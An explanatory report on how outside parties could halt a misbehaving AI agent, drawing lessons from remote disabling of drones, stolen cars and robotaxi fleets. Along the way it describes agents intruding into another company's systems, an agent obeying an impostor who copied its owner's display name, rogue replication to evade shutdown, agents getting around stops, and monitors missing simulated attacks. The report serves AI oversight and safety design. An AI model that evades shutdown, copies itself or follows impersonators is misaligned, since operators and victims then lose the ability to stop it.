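# Stopping a misbehaving AI agent from outside: what remote disabling of drones, vehicles and industrial controllers shows

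## What it means to stop an AI agent from outside

An AI agent is an AI model that software runs in a loop, letting it use tools and take many steps without a person approving each one. The agent's operator, meaning whoever runs it, normally also stops it. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that agents it was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for developers. The disclosure made it a practical question whether anyone else (the company that hosts the model, a victim, an infrastructure company, a state) could reliably stop an agent. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) recounts that Hugging Face shut the intruders out without knowing where they came from. The same week, two members of the US Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act, according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026).

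### The parts of a running agent

NIST, the US government's standards institute, defines an AI agent in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) as consisting of at least one generative model and "scaffolding software" that gives the model tools. It helps to split these two parts further when considering how to stop an agent.

The model is a very large file of numbers used to turn an input, mostly text, into an output. This takes specialised processors, which usually sit in the data centre of the company that hosts the model (the provider). An ordinary program runs around the model. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) describes its basic cycle: the program receives a prompt, calls the model, executes an action, observes the result and starts again. The program also supplies memory, since the model keeps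 nothing between calls. It acts through tools, such as a web browser, a file system or a payment service, and most tools require a credential (a password, key or token that gives access). The program runs on a host machine, which is often separate from the one that runs the model and may belong to a different company.

Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, explains that a model that "sends an email" only produces text requesting one, and the program that holds the mail account sends it. A model can therefore write that it refuses to shut down, but the refusal has no effect unless the program carries it out. The program is conventional software, so someone can stop it with conventional measures such as revoking a credential, closing an account or cutting a connection. This is probably the most encouraging fact for anyone who wants to stop an agent from outside.

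Stopping an agent from outside is harder because its parts usually have different owners. In the typical arrangement that *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) describes, a cloud company hosts the program, a model company controls the model, tool companies run their own interfaces, and the business using the agent supplies code and data. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the public documentation of 30 widely used agents and found the same fragmentation. OpenAI controls both the model and the surrounding software of its ChatGPT Agent, but with HubSpot's Breeze, HubSpot runs the platform, OpenAI supplies the models and the customer configures the agent. Neither HubSpot nor the customer can see everything the other has contributed. An operator who downloads a model and runs it on its own hardware has no separate company to ask for help.

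Perez lists six places where someone could halt a running agent. The provider controls two of them, the model's output and the servers that compute it. The operator controls the agent's access to tools, and either the operator or a cloud company controls the host machine. Chip makers or regulators have some control over the processors, and a utility or data centre can cut the electricity. Acting at only one of these places stops the agent only partially. If the provider stops returning the model's output, the agent's program keeps running, and so do any tool calls it has already issued. If the cloud company shuts down the host machine, someone can start the same program on another.

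### Two senses of "outside"

"Outside" can mean outside the agent's decisions or outside the operator's organisation. Either can occur without the other, though people tend to confuse the two.

A stop can be "from outside" in two senses. It can come from outside the organisation that runs the agent, and it can work without the agent's cooperation. An operator who kills the program on its own server does so from inside the organisation, but doesn't need the agent to cooperate. A stranger who writes to the agent and asks it to stop is outside the organisation, but the request works only if the model complies. Perez cites a documented case in which an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator rights to a stranger who had only changed his display name to match the owner's. A provider that stops answering the agent's requests is outside in both senses.

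An *external stop* is any halt that starts outside the agent's decision-making, and an *outside party* is anyone who tries to halt the agent but is not its operator. The case of the stranger with the borrowed display name shows that it can be unclear whether a stop is external, because his message came from outside the agent but took effect through its decisions. Perez argues that a dependable stop requires controls that the agent cannot alter or bypass, since a written instruction to permit shutdown is only one more input to the model's decisions.

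### Four ways to stop unwanted payments

Suppose an agent that pays a company's invoices starts sending money to the wrong accounts. People might respond in four ways, each of which depends on something different.

One way to stop an agent is a *stop command*, a message telling the machine to halt, which works only if the machine receives and executes it. The command could be a button in the agent's control panel, in which case the program exits, or a sentence addressed to the model, in which case the result depends on how the model responds. Staufer and colleagues found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of their 30 agents. For four others, all able to run autonomously, they found none, and some business platforms offered only a choice between stopping every agent and withdrawing the whole deployment. These controls belong to the user, so a clerk at the bank who sees the payments going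 out cannot use them.

*Remote disabling* means removing from a distance something the machine needs in order to run. The provider could close the account through which the program calls the model, or the cloud company could switch off the host machine. Neither step requires getting a message to the agent. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes a similar product that Salesforce's MuleSoft already sells. It can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a company's entire account, and then blocks the credentials the agent needs. Here again, the operator controls the product.

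In a *takeover*, someone replaces the operator's control with their own, so the machine follows their commands. Whoever held the operator's account could tell the agent to stop paying invoices and to cancel pending payments. Takeover is the only one of the four that can use the agent itself to help with the clean-up. It is also the most dangerous to leave available, because someone with that control could also send the money elsewhere.

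*Containment* shuts the agent out of particular systems, though it may still run elsewhere. When the bank refuses the agent's payment key, payments from that account stop. But the agent is still running, and Perez points out that a program cut off from one tool may retry, switch to another tool or take a different route. If the agent also has a company credit card, it could still spend the company's money.

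Revoking a credential can therefore either disable an agent or contain it, depending on what the credential gives access to. An agent is contained if it loses its bank key, because it loses access to only one system, but it is disabled if it loses its key to the model, because it cannot take another step without the model.

None of the four reverses completed payments, recalls sent messages or restores altered records, and orders already in the bank's queue may still go through after the halt.

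### Six conditions for an outside stop

For an outside party to halt an agent, someone must notice the misbehaviour, find the agent, get an action through to it and, where acceptance matters, have that action accepted as genuine. The agent must then halt in a safe state and stay halted. Failure at any point is enough to defeat the stop, which makes "reliably" a demanding word. If each condition held nine times out of ten, given that the earlier ones had held, the whole stop would work only about 53 percent of the time. At 99 times out of a hundred it would work about 94 percent of the time. (These are illustrations; nobody has measured the real rates.)

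It is hard to notice an agent misbehaving, because it can drift from its task in small steps that each look sensible. Even developers monitoring their own models miss a good deal. According to Axios, Anthropic ran its automated monitoring ten times on 40 simulated attacks; it missed half of them every time and reliably caught only eight. An outside party usually sees less than the developer, perhaps only the payments that arrive or the traffic on its own servers. People who do notice a problem may still not act. Perez describes a man who was caught in an escalator at a station near Boston in February 2026. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button beside them, and he died ten days later.

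Finding the agent can mean finding the machine it runs on or finding the party responsible for it. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists tracking down the physical hardware as an emergency measure, and considers shutdown relatively straightforward if the system is confined to data centres. Often the name of the operator or provider would be enough, since either could then act, but agents are not easy to trace to them. Of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues examined, only seven published stable identifiers that would let a website recognise their traffic, and six presented themselves as ordinary browsers.

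Next, the action has to reach the agent in time. A stop command needs a working channel to the program, while remote disabling may need only someone at the cloud company who answers the phone at any hour. Speed matters because the agent keeps acting until it is stopped. In one of Perez's scenarios, an agent sells off a portfolio faster than its owner can read the confirmations.

A stop command depends heavily on the agent accepting it, while a power cut hardly does. A machine that halts for anyone who asks is easy to sabotage, as the case of the display name suggests, so it needs authentication, a check that the command comes from its stated sender. Remote disabling does not require the agent's acceptance, but it mostly moves the problem to the provider or cloud company, which still has to decide whether the person demanding the shutdown is a genuine victim or a hostile competitor.

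A *safe state* is the condition in which a stopped machine does the least harm, which is not always standing still. The EU's AI Act requires that people be able to stop high-risk AI systems in a safe state, but Perez observes that it never defines one. Stopping immediately is probably fine for a payment agent, but an agent halfway through moving patient records from one database to another could leave both databases wrong. Cutting the power may also destroy logs that investigators would need.

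The agent then has to stay halted. A scheduled job or a colleague who doesn't know it was stopped can restart it. A more serious threat is what *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls rogue replication, in which an agent copies itself, obtains its own computing resources and evades shutdown. Once copies are running in many places, no single party can stop them all.

Lawful authority is a different sort of condition because it concerns the person acting, not the stop itself. A victim who broke into the cloud server and killed the program might satisfy all six conditions and still have committed a crime. Perez had two language models code roughly 1,400 recorded incidents of AI harm, and in about 80 percent of the 1,213 he retained, nobody stopped the system. Among cases where a stop had been possible in principle, those involving informational, economic and societal harms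 usually lacked anyone with clear authority to act, while those involving agents or physical harms mostly lacked the technical means. The 80 percent figure probably overstates how often AI failures in general go unstopped, since a fault that someone catches early is less likely to enter a database of harms. But the split suggests that giving more people permission to stop agents would achieve little unless they also had the technical means to do it.

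### Drones, cars, controllers and agents

People have been trying for years to stop other machines from a distance, and the record of successes and failures is much longer than it is for AI agents. Three useful comparisons are drones, cars, and industrial controllers, which are small computers that run equipment such as pumps and valves.

| | Body | Command channel | Number of copies | Known owner |
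|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone | One airframe, in a definite place | Usually a radio link to a pilot; some fly a pre-set route | One | Sometimes; the pilot may be out of sight and the drone unregistered |
| Car | One vehicle on a road | The driver's controls, plus a mobile connection to the maker in many newer cars | One | Usually, through registration |
| Industrial controller | A unit wired to equipment in a fixed plant | The plant's network, often with a separate emergency stop | One, or a few deliberate backups | Yes, the plant's operator |
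| AI agent | None of its own; it runs on one or more host machines | The operator's control panel, messages to the model, accounts with the provider and cloud company | One to very many, and easy to restart elsewhere | Often unknown to the people it affects |

The comparison between AI agents and remotely disabled machines works best one condition at a time. A receiver's ability to tell a genuine command from a forged one depends on how engineers designed the message and the check, and much less on what kind of machine it is. A sudden stop may be safe or dangerous, depending on what the system is doing at the time, whether that is transferring a database or driving in the fast lane.

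The comparison with drones is least useful for judging which is harder to stop. An agent can be easier to stop from outside, even though it has no fixed body and a drone has one body and one radio link. A drone carries its own battery and flight computer, while an agent on a hosted model has to call its provider at every turn of its loop. Most of the agents that Staufer and colleagues studied, apart from those made by the leading AI companies themselves and by Chinese developers, relied on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, so three companies could together cut off a large share of the market. No one has comparable leverage over drones in flight. This advantage disappears when an agent's operator runs a downloaded model on its own machines.

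The older machines also make the problem look easier than it is. Stopping one copy of an AI agent may leave a dozen others working on the same task, while halting one drone does not. A capable agent may be able to work out how a stop operates and get around it, whereas a train, as Perez puts it, resists stopping only through momentum.

The opponent may also be different. When police try to bring down a drone over an airport or halt a stolen car, the person in control usually wants it to keep going. The operator of a misbehaving agent may want it stopped as much as the victim does, and may not know that the agent is theirs. The drone and car cases are therefore good evidence about overcoming an unwilling person, but they offer very little about a machine that resists being stopped while its operator is trying to help.

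## Taking control of a drone in flight

In a takeover of a drone in flight, the drone must stop responding to the pilot's commands and, at the same time, start responding to someone else's. US officials tend to report takeovers and other methods of ending a flight together as "mitigation", so it is hard to tell from their figures how often anyone has taken control.

### What each method acts on

An ordinary consumer drone depends on two kinds of radio signal. One is the link to the pilot's handset, which carries commands up and usually video down. The other comes from navigation satellites such as GPS and lets the drone compute its position. An onboard flight computer combines these signals with readings from other sensors, so a drone told to hover will hold its place without further input from the pilot.

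FAA, DOJ, FCC and DHS (2020), the US agencies for aviation, justice, communications and homeland security, describe what the main counter-drone methods interfere with. Jamming drowns out a radio signal, which takes control away from the pilot without giving it to anyone else. Spoofing replaces a genuine signal with a forged one. In navigation spoofing, the forged signal imitates those from satellites, so the drone computes a false position and corrects for an error that doesn't exist. Hacking targets the command link or the onboard computer, and most products sold as takeover tools work through the command link. Nets, projectiles and lasers act on the aircraft itself and need no signal.

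What a drone does after jamming depends on how its manufacturer or pilot set it up. INTERPOL (2022), in a report with the Norwegian police, explains that most drones that lose their link hover, land or return to their starting point, while those that lack such a fail-safe either crash or fly away. It adds that drones do not reliably behave as designed. A drone on a stored route may continue because it wasn't using the link.

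INTERPOL calls a countermeasure "cooperative" if it relies on the drone behaving as its designers intended, and jamming is its main example. Takeover through the command link seems to belong in the same group, since the drone has to obey the new operator's commands as it did the pilot's, whereas a net works even if the drone doesn't behave as designed.

### Navigation spoofing in Texas and Iran

The best-documented public attempt to commandeer a drone took place in June 2012, when Todd Humphreys and his students at the University of Texas at Austin tested navigation spoofing at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico, at the invitation of the Department of Homeland Security. They targeted the university's own Hornet Mini, an $80,000 miniature helicopter of a type that police forces used. *Todd Humphreys' Radionavigation Lab Demonstrates First Successful 'Spoofing' of UAVs* (2012), an account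 from the university's wireless research group, WNCG, describes how the team transmitted counterfeit satellite signals from a hilltop while the helicopter hovered. The autopilot registered a climb that wasn't happening and descended to compensate. A safety pilot took manual control just before the helicopter would have hit the ground.

The University of Texas at Austin's *Todd Humphreys’ Research Team Demonstrates First Successful GPS Spoofing of UAV* (2012) called this the first unequivocal demonstration that such a hijacking was feasible. In *Drone Hack*, Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys (2012) reported short-term control in three dimensions across the White Sands tests and an earlier trial at the university. They wrote that making a drone crash was not difficult but that fine control "certainly is", partly because whoever sends the false signals must know the drone's true position from moment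 to moment.

Two years later, Kerns, Shepard and colleagues (2014), in *Unmanned Aircraft Capture and Control Via GPS Spoofing*, formally defined a drone as "captured" once the spoofer can eventually set the position and velocity that the drone computes for itself. Capture is weaker than takeover because it affects the drone's estimates and leaves the pilot's link intact. The safety pilot at White Sands could step in because that link still worked, and a hostile pilot watching the aircraft might have done the same. The 2014 paper reports that its field test achieved capture and "rudimentary control", but the drone then made navigation errors it could not recover from and crashed, so the spoofing stopped it without landing it safely.

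In December 2011 an American RQ-170, a surveillance drone operated by the CIA, disappeared over Iran and soon appeared on Iranian state television almost undamaged. According to GCN (2013), a trade publication for government technology staff, an Iranian engineer told the *Christian Science Monitor* that Iran had gained control of the drone by combining jamming and spoofing. He said that jamming cut the drone's link to its operators, which made it fly itself home, and that false navigation signals led it to land in Iran instead.

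SecurityWeek reported that the US Air Force denied this and said it knew the cause, but WNCG noted in 2012 that neither the CIA nor the Pentagon had explained how the aircraft came down intact. Shepard and colleagues called the Iranian claims "highly questionable", because a military drone should have been navigating by encrypted signals that are extremely hard to forge. If the engineer was right, this was a far more impressive feat than anything the Texas team managed. But the evidence consists of one interview with an interested party and a denial from another, so the case can't support much of an argument either way.

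### What independent tests have measured

Official tests of counter-drone equipment have produced a few figures, mostly about jamming. In September 2021 INTERPOL and the Norwegian police spent three days testing 17 systems at Oslo's main airport while it stayed open. On the last day they tried nine jammers, each against a new DJI Mini 2, a small consumer drone. Each supplier chose a starting distance and jammed for ten seconds. If the pilot still had control, the drone moved 100 metres closer and the supplier tried again.

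Seven of the nine jammers eventually broke the pilot's control. One never did, and the testers disqualified another because it also jammed GPS, which much of the airport's equipment relies on. None of the seven worked at the distance its supplier had chosen. One started at 1,500 metres but worked only at 500, and another started at 1,000 but worked only at 300. The conditions favoured the jammers, since the suppliers' own trained staff operated them and nobody had modified the drones. Even when a jammer succeeded, the drone began its automatic return, so the manufacturer rather than the police had determined what it did next.

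D-Fend Solutions (2021), an Israeli company, announced that its EnforceAir system had taken control of a drone and landed it safely during the final programme of the Oslo exercise. INTERPOL's report, however, states that every countermeasure in the exercise was a jammer. The company may have given a demonstration outside the scored tests, but its own announcement is the only public evidence of the landing.

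The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ran a much larger programme, with 14,772 drone flights at five airports. *Section 383 Update and UAS Detection System Process* (Lyons and Patterson, 2024) reported that the programme evaluated nine technologies for stopping drones, including types called "RF Takeover" (takeover by radio) and "RF Interruption". Three of the nine completed the programme. Across detection and stopping systems together, the main reasons for failure were radio problems and poor performance.

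That 33 percent is the share of products that got through the programme, and it doesn't measure how often any of them brought a drone under control. Lyons and Patterson also don't separate takeover from interruption. No official body appears to have published a success rate per attempt for takeover, so a buyer has to rely largely on the companies that sell it. There is some reason for caution about their claims. According to the four agencies' 2020 advisory, the FAA had seen "significant deviations" between vendors' claims and real-world operation for detection systems, and detection is easier than takeover.

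### Police and battlefield use in 2025 and 2026

The largest public use of drone takeover was at the 2026 football World Cup. *Playbook or Rental?* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains why police guarding a stadium would rather capture a drone than destroy or jam it. Hitting a drone over a crowd may drop debris on people. Jamming interferes with the stadium's own radio traffic, and the drone still has to come down somewhere. Officials estimated that they had about 90 seconds after detecting a drone to decide what to do. The equipment they chose included a net that tows the drone away and a Sentrycs system that reads a drone's control link and lands it at a set spot.

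DroneDJ's *How police quietly took control of rogue World Cup drones* (2026) reports that more than 20 agencies deployed D-Fend's system at the World Cup. Police in Atlanta, Cobb County and Mexico City have confirmed using it and praised it, but gave no figures. The Miami Herald reported that the FBI had more than once taken over drones near the stadium in Inglewood, California, and brought them to the ground. So police do seem to take over drones in the field, but how often they try and fail is unknown.

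The official totals for the 2026 World Cup don't show how many drones were taken over in flight. In early July, DroneDJ's *1,100 drones challenge FIFA World Cup security, 500 already seized* (2026) reported that officials had detected 1,139 drones, "mitigated" more than 300 without force and seized more than 500. Officials would not disclose how they had neutralised them. By 15 July the FBI had detected nearly 1,600, according to Police1 (2026), and the final count of seizures passed 700. FBI director Kash Patel said "we took down over 700 drones" in a statement published by the U.S. Department of Transportation (2026).

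Dividing one number by the other gives about 44 percent, but that isn't a reliable success rate for taking control of drones in flight. An unknown share of the 700 seizures presumably involved an officer walking up to a hobbyist, which is a sensible way to stop a drone but doesn't use its radio link. FedScoop's *Drones in Dallas* (2026) describes how seizures could happen in that city, where agencies took more than 90 drones. Police used their own drones to help the FBI find the pilot on the ground, and officers then went to talk to him. Many pilots hadn't known about the flight restrictions.

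The civilian arrangements had also faced only hobbyists and no hardened threat, according to CSIS. Wars involve tougher opponents but provide surprisingly little evidence about takeover. CSIS says that Ukrainian air defences downed more than three-quarters of the drones in one recent attack and credits the skill of their crews, but it doesn't separate the results for guns, interceptors and electronic methods. Armies also have less need to land a drone gently, because they can usually shoot at it without worrying much about what is underneath.

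### Why takeover needs a known link

A takeover system has to transmit commands that the drone will accept as its pilot's, so the system's makers must already know how that model's link works, whereas a jammer only has to overpower the signal. DroneLife (2026) describes EnforceAir as meant for "supported drones". INTERPOL found a similar limit in radio-based detection at Oslo. The systems there compared what they received with a library of known signals, so they were more likely to detect the most popular makes, and home-built or modified drones might have produced different results. Takeover therefore works best on popular, unmodified drones. Most drones near a World Cup stadium fit that description, but few of those used in a planned attack do.

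Some drones cannot be taken over by radio because they receive no radio commands. A fibre-guided drone, a type that both Russian and Ukrainian forces fly, unwinds a thin optical fibre that carries the pilot's commands as light, so radio jamming does not affect them. A drone that navigates by itself, following a stored route or matching what its camera records against a map, has no incoming commands to replace. False satellite signals may still throw a self-navigating drone off course if it depends on them, and a net or a bullet can stop either kind.

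If a self-navigating drone has no receiver for commands, even the person who launched it can't call it back after discovering a mistake.

### The manufacturer's route

A manufacturer can control a drone without hacking it, because it writes the software that flies the drone. In 2013, DJI, the Chinese company that is the world's largest drone maker, introduced geofencing, in which the drone checks its position against a map and does not enter restricted areas. Fortune (2015) reported that a "mandatory" update would bring a new version to DJI's main product lines in the United States and Europe, with a startup supplying data on temporary restrictions such as those around stadiums. Geofencing contains a drone rather than taking it over, since the drone can still fly anywhere the map allows.

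On 13 January 2025 DJI relaxed the system in the United States, a year after it began doing so in Europe. DJI (2025) announced that its former no-fly zones would become "Enhanced Warning Zones", where the app alerts pilots but lets them decide whether to fly. The affected areas included airports, power plants and the White House, according to heise online's *DJI no longer wants to prevent drone flights in no-fly zones*. The company argued that regulators now publish their own maps, that a drone's broadcast identification makes enforcement easier, and that the operator bears final responsibility. It also said geofencing had always been a tool for education, not enforcement, according to Newsshooter.

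This method had advantages over anything the police had at the World Cup. It covered most of DJI's products at once, required no equipment at the stadium, and worked without anyone having to find the drone or work out its radio link. But it lasted only as long as DJI chose to keep it, and even the new maps didn't take effect until pilots clicked "Update".

It's hard to say how much protection was lost when DJI's restrictions ended. Nearly 1,600 drones flew near World Cup venues some eighteen months later, which looks like a consequence. But CSIS reports that the National Football League tracked 2,845 drone incidents in 2023, when the restrictions were still in force. Some of those drones must have come from other makers or flown where DJI's map had no restriction. A geofence is a rule loaded in advance, and it can't stop a drone from misbehaving in permitted airspace.

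### From drones to AI agents

One could argue that because police can take over a drone and land it, an outside party should be able to take over a misbehaving AI agent and tell it to stop. This argument depends on three premises.

1. The agent has a command channel, through which someone can direct it while it runs.
2. An outsider can enter that channel.
3. The agent follows whoever holds the channel.

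All three hold fairly well for a popular consumer drone under manual control. A harder case is an agent whose operator gave it a week's work and has not contacted it since. The agent needs no further commands to continue.

Such an agent may well have a command channel, as most of those that Staufer and colleagues reviewed did. But the channel matters much less than it does for a drone with a pilot, because the agent doesn't need messages from its operator to keep working. A piloted drone responds when its link goes silent, for instance by landing, whereas someone who jammed or seized the agent's channel and then sent nothing would see no change. In this respect the agent resembles the drone on a stored route, although its designers could give it a lost-link rule, such as halting unless the operator checks in every hour.

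Cutting the agent's connection to a hosted model would still halt it, but that would disable the agent remotely without taking control of it. The nearest equivalent for a drone would be draining its battery from the ground.

An agent's control channel is probably harder to enter than a drone's. A drone's radio link crosses open air, where anyone near enough can receive it, and every drone of the same model uses much the same link. An agent's control panel normally sits behind a login and an encrypted connection, and being near the server doesn't help an outsider. An outsider would realistically need the operator's credentials or help from a provider or platform company that already has administrative access, and such a company is in a position like DJI's rather than the police's. A victim may also not know which channel to look for. Hugging Face had no practical way to take over its intruders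 because it didn't know where they came from.

Whether the agent would obey whoever has taken over the channel depends on which part of it receives the command. The software around the model executes a valid instruction much as a drone does, whatever the model is doing. The model is less predictable. The agent in Perez's display-name case followed a newcomer far too readily, while another might treat the same message as a distraction from its task. Commands to drones can also be forged, but a drone's flight computer responds to a given command the same way each time.

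The argument therefore works best for an agent that checks in with its operator at every stage, but the operator could usually stop such an agent without help. To stop an agent that runs unattended, an outsider who gets into the channel still has to send every copy a command that it will act on.

AI agents are open to something like navigation spoofing too. An agent acts on the documents, web pages and tool results it reads, so false ones could send it off course even when no one controls its command channel. The Texas experiments suggest that this is a poor way to stop anything. Corrupting the helicopter's navigation data was enough to bring it down, but it gave the researchers only crude control over where the helicopter went, and a pilot with a working link was needed to prevent a crash.

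## Disabling vehicles remotely and reaching a safe state

The risk of cutting a car's power depends on where the car is at the time, although it looks much lower than for a drone, which would fall out of the sky. A stationary car is in its safe state, the state in which it does the least harm, if it is at the kerb but not if it is on a railway crossing.

California's rules for driverless cars have separate terms for good and bad stops. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles defines a "minimal risk condition" as a "stable, stopped condition" that a car enters to reduce the risk of a crash when it can't or shouldn't finish its trip. A "vehicle immobilization" is a stop in an active traffic lane after which someone has to drive the car away or retrieve it. A car that comes to a stable stop in the fast lane could probably meet both definitions.

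### When switching off causes the crash

In October 2021 a test car belonging to Pony.ai, a driverless-car company, hit a centre divider and a traffic sign in California. Federal investigators traced the crash to tiny rounding errors, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a briefing for legislators. The errors caused a diagnostic check to flag a mismatch between the car's position and its map when there was none. The driving system shut down, and the car struck the sign within 2.5 seconds.

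The engineers presumably meant the shutdown as a precaution, but a moving car needs continuous steering and braking, and shutting down the system that supplied them was more dangerous than the rounding error. California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, the rules for commercial services, now requires manufacturers to describe how a car with a failing driving system will move clear of traffic where practicable and keep operating until it reaches a place where it can make a controlled stop. The car therefore needs enough working equipment after the failure to drive itself to such a place.

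### Stolen cars, unpaid loans and looted harvesters

OnStar, General Motors' connected-car service, can slow a stolen car while the thief is driving it. GM's *About OnStar Stolen Vehicle Assistance* says that OnStar's advisers start helping once the owner has filed a police report. Before slowing the car, the adviser confirms that officers have it in sight and rechecks its location and description, according to OnStar's *Where Do You Think You’re Going, Car Thieves?*. The adviser then sends a signal that gradually reduces engine power. According to PursuitResponse, a website about police pursuits, the steering and brakes keep working, and OnStar can restore power after the arrest so that someone can drive the car away.

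When the company announced the service for its 2009 models, OnStar's president said it would remove "the control of the horsepower from the thief". Schneier quoted him in *OnStar to Stop Cars Remotely* and doubted that the idea was a good one. But the design is hard to fault as a way of reaching a safe state, because it takes away the power the thief needs to escape while leaving him enough control to avoid hitting anyone. It requires an adviser on the line and an officer watching the road. Five years after the launch, GM was performing five to seven slowdowns a month, few enough for someone to look properly at each one.

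OnStar also offers Remote Ignition Block, which prevents the engine from starting again once it is off. Nobody needs to watch the car, because the block can't take effect in traffic unless the driver has already switched off the engine. However, it doesn't help end a chase.

Some American car lenders use much the same method on borrowers who miss payments. A starter-interrupt device breaks the circuit to the starter motor. A running engine no longer needs the starter, so the device normally acts only on a parked car. This protects other drivers, but a parked car isn't always in a safe state for its owner. The New York Times reported in 2014 that a Las Vegas woman, three days behind on a payment, couldn't start her van to take her feverish, asthmatic daughter to an emergency room. These systems can also be abused. In 2010 a former employee of a Texas dealer used one to disable more than a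 hundred customers' cars.

The best-known wartime case involves farm machinery. In May 2022 CNN reported that Russian troops had taken 27 machines, worth nearly $5 million, from a John Deere dealer in the occupied Ukrainian city of Melitopol. Some went to Chechnya, where the new owners couldn't start the combine harvesters because someone had locked them remotely. CNN's source was an unnamed local businessman. If he was right, this was among the safest kinds of remote disabling, since a harvester that won't start in a yard endangers nobody. Locking the machines didn't get them back, though, and the businessman said the thieves were looking for specialists to unlock them.

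All of these designs remove the ability to drive and differ mainly in when they do so. Waiting until the machine is stationary requires almost no knowledge of its surroundings, but disabling it while it moves requires a good deal, which OnStar gets from the police officer following the car.

### The Cruise collision

Driverless cars are the physical machines most like AI agents, because software chooses each move and there may be nobody on board to take over. Their manufacturers have to decide in advance what the car should do when something goes wrong.

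On 2 October 2023 a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then moved off and dragged her 20 feet, according to the California State Assembly's briefing. When Cruise recalled 950 cars the following month, it told federal regulators that its collision software could make a car pull over after a crash when it should stay where it was.

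The Cruise car dragged a woman as it pulled over because its software had not registered that she was underneath. Pulling over is sensible after most collisions, and California's rules favour getting out of traffic, but here trying to reach a usually safer state caused harm. The DMV withdrew Cruise's driverless permit after allegations that the company had paused its video of the crash before the dragging began, and GM later ended the robotaxi service.

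One collision can't show how often this happens, but it matters to anyone designing a way to stop a vehicle from outside. If someone had remotely ordered the same car to pull over, it would have injured the woman just as badly. "Freeze" and "get out of the way" are different commands, and choosing between them takes information about the scene. The car usually has more of that information than the person sending the order, which is a reason to let the person decide whether the car stops and let the car decide how. But a car that is misbehaving because it misreads its surroundings shouldn't be trusted with that choice.

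### Fleets that stop together

Waymo, the Alphabet company that runs the largest robotaxi service in California, had the opposite problem in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a power cut darkened traffic signals across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but occasionally send a request for a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). But so many requests came in at about the same time that the remote staff couldn't keep up, and cars waited in the road for answers. The outage also hit mobile networks, as Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported, and this probably made the delays worse.

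The California State Assembly's briefing counts 1,593 times when a Waymo stopped for two minutes or more. City dispatchers called the company 31 times to have cars moved and spent 53 minutes on hold on one call. The mayor eventually contacted Waymo's chief executive personally.

Asking a person for help is a reasonable fallback when one car can't handle a situation, but it works badly when a whole fleet has trouble for the same reason. Suppose 1,000 cars each need one minute of help an hour. If the requests arrive evenly, about 17 people can handle them. If they all arrive together, those 17 people need about an hour to answer them, and some cars block a junction for most of that time. (These numbers are invented; Waymo's staffing that day isn't public.) A company that tested its cars one at a time would never notice this problem.

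Waymo eventually directed its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to its depots in waves, according to Smart Cities Dive. It also began updating their software to give them more information about regional power cuts. In an earthquake, stationary cars might block ambulances, and Philip Koopman, an expert on autonomous vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, told Insurance Journal that regulators should demand "some sort of proof that the earthquake scenario will be handled properly".

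Fleets have stopped together at least three more times in 2026, each time for a different reason.

On 31 March more than 100 robotaxis run by Apollo Go, a service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped in Wuhan at about the same time. *Over 100 Self-Driving Robotaxis Stop Working Simultaneously* (Spooky, 2026), a post on the website Oddity Central that draws on a statement by the city's traffic police, reports that some passengers stayed inside for up to 90 minutes. Some couldn't open the doors, and others were afraid to step out into heavy traffic. The cause was still unclear nine days later. To passengers, a deliberate shutdown of the whole fleet would look much like this malfunction, so the incident gives a fair idea of how such a shutdown would affect them.

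Dozens of Waymos got stuck in traffic near San Francisco's Presidio park after the Fourth of July fireworks, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*. Waiting was safe enough at first, but some cars used up the battery power they needed to leave and had to be towed. Trock (2026), in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*, reported that these cars blocked traffic for hours.

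Waymo handled the storm of 18 November somewhat better. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* reports that Waymo had tracked the weather and reduced its fleet beforehand, then paused the service at around 11 a.m. One car still blocked a flooded junction, and another broke down elsewhere in the city. Campbell (2026), in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, reported that the stuck cars caused traffic jams. Pausing the service keeps more cars from driving into floodwater, but someone still has to retrieve the cars that are already stuck.

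### California's emergency orders

During the December power cut, people outside Waymo who wanted to intervene were mostly trying to get its cars moving. A 2024 California law, which took effect on 1 July 2026, requires a manufacturer's remote staff to be able to immobilise a car, let an emergency official move it, or move it as the official directs, according to the text on FindLaw.

The law also lets police officers, firefighters and dispatchers send a manufacturer an "emergency geofencing message" ordering it to keep its cars out of an area. Cars already inside must leave and others may not enter, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), which announced the detailed rules on 28 April. A manufacturer whose cars do not comply risks having its permit restricted or suspended.

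| Manufacturer's duty | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Answer the emergency telephone line | 30 seconds |
| Answer an official using the car's voice link | 30 seconds |
| Direct the fleet to leave or avoid an area | 2 minutes |
| Pass a police notice of a traffic violation to the DMV | 72 hours, or 24 if the officer reports a clear danger |

The two-minute limit covers sending the direction and sets no deadline for the last car to leave. How long that takes depends on the traffic, the car and its mobile connection, and a car with a flat battery can't leave at all. Before sending any messages, an official must ask the manufacturer to set up the arrangement, and the manufacturer has up to 30 business days to do so. For an emergency that comes without warning, the arrangement has to be in place already.

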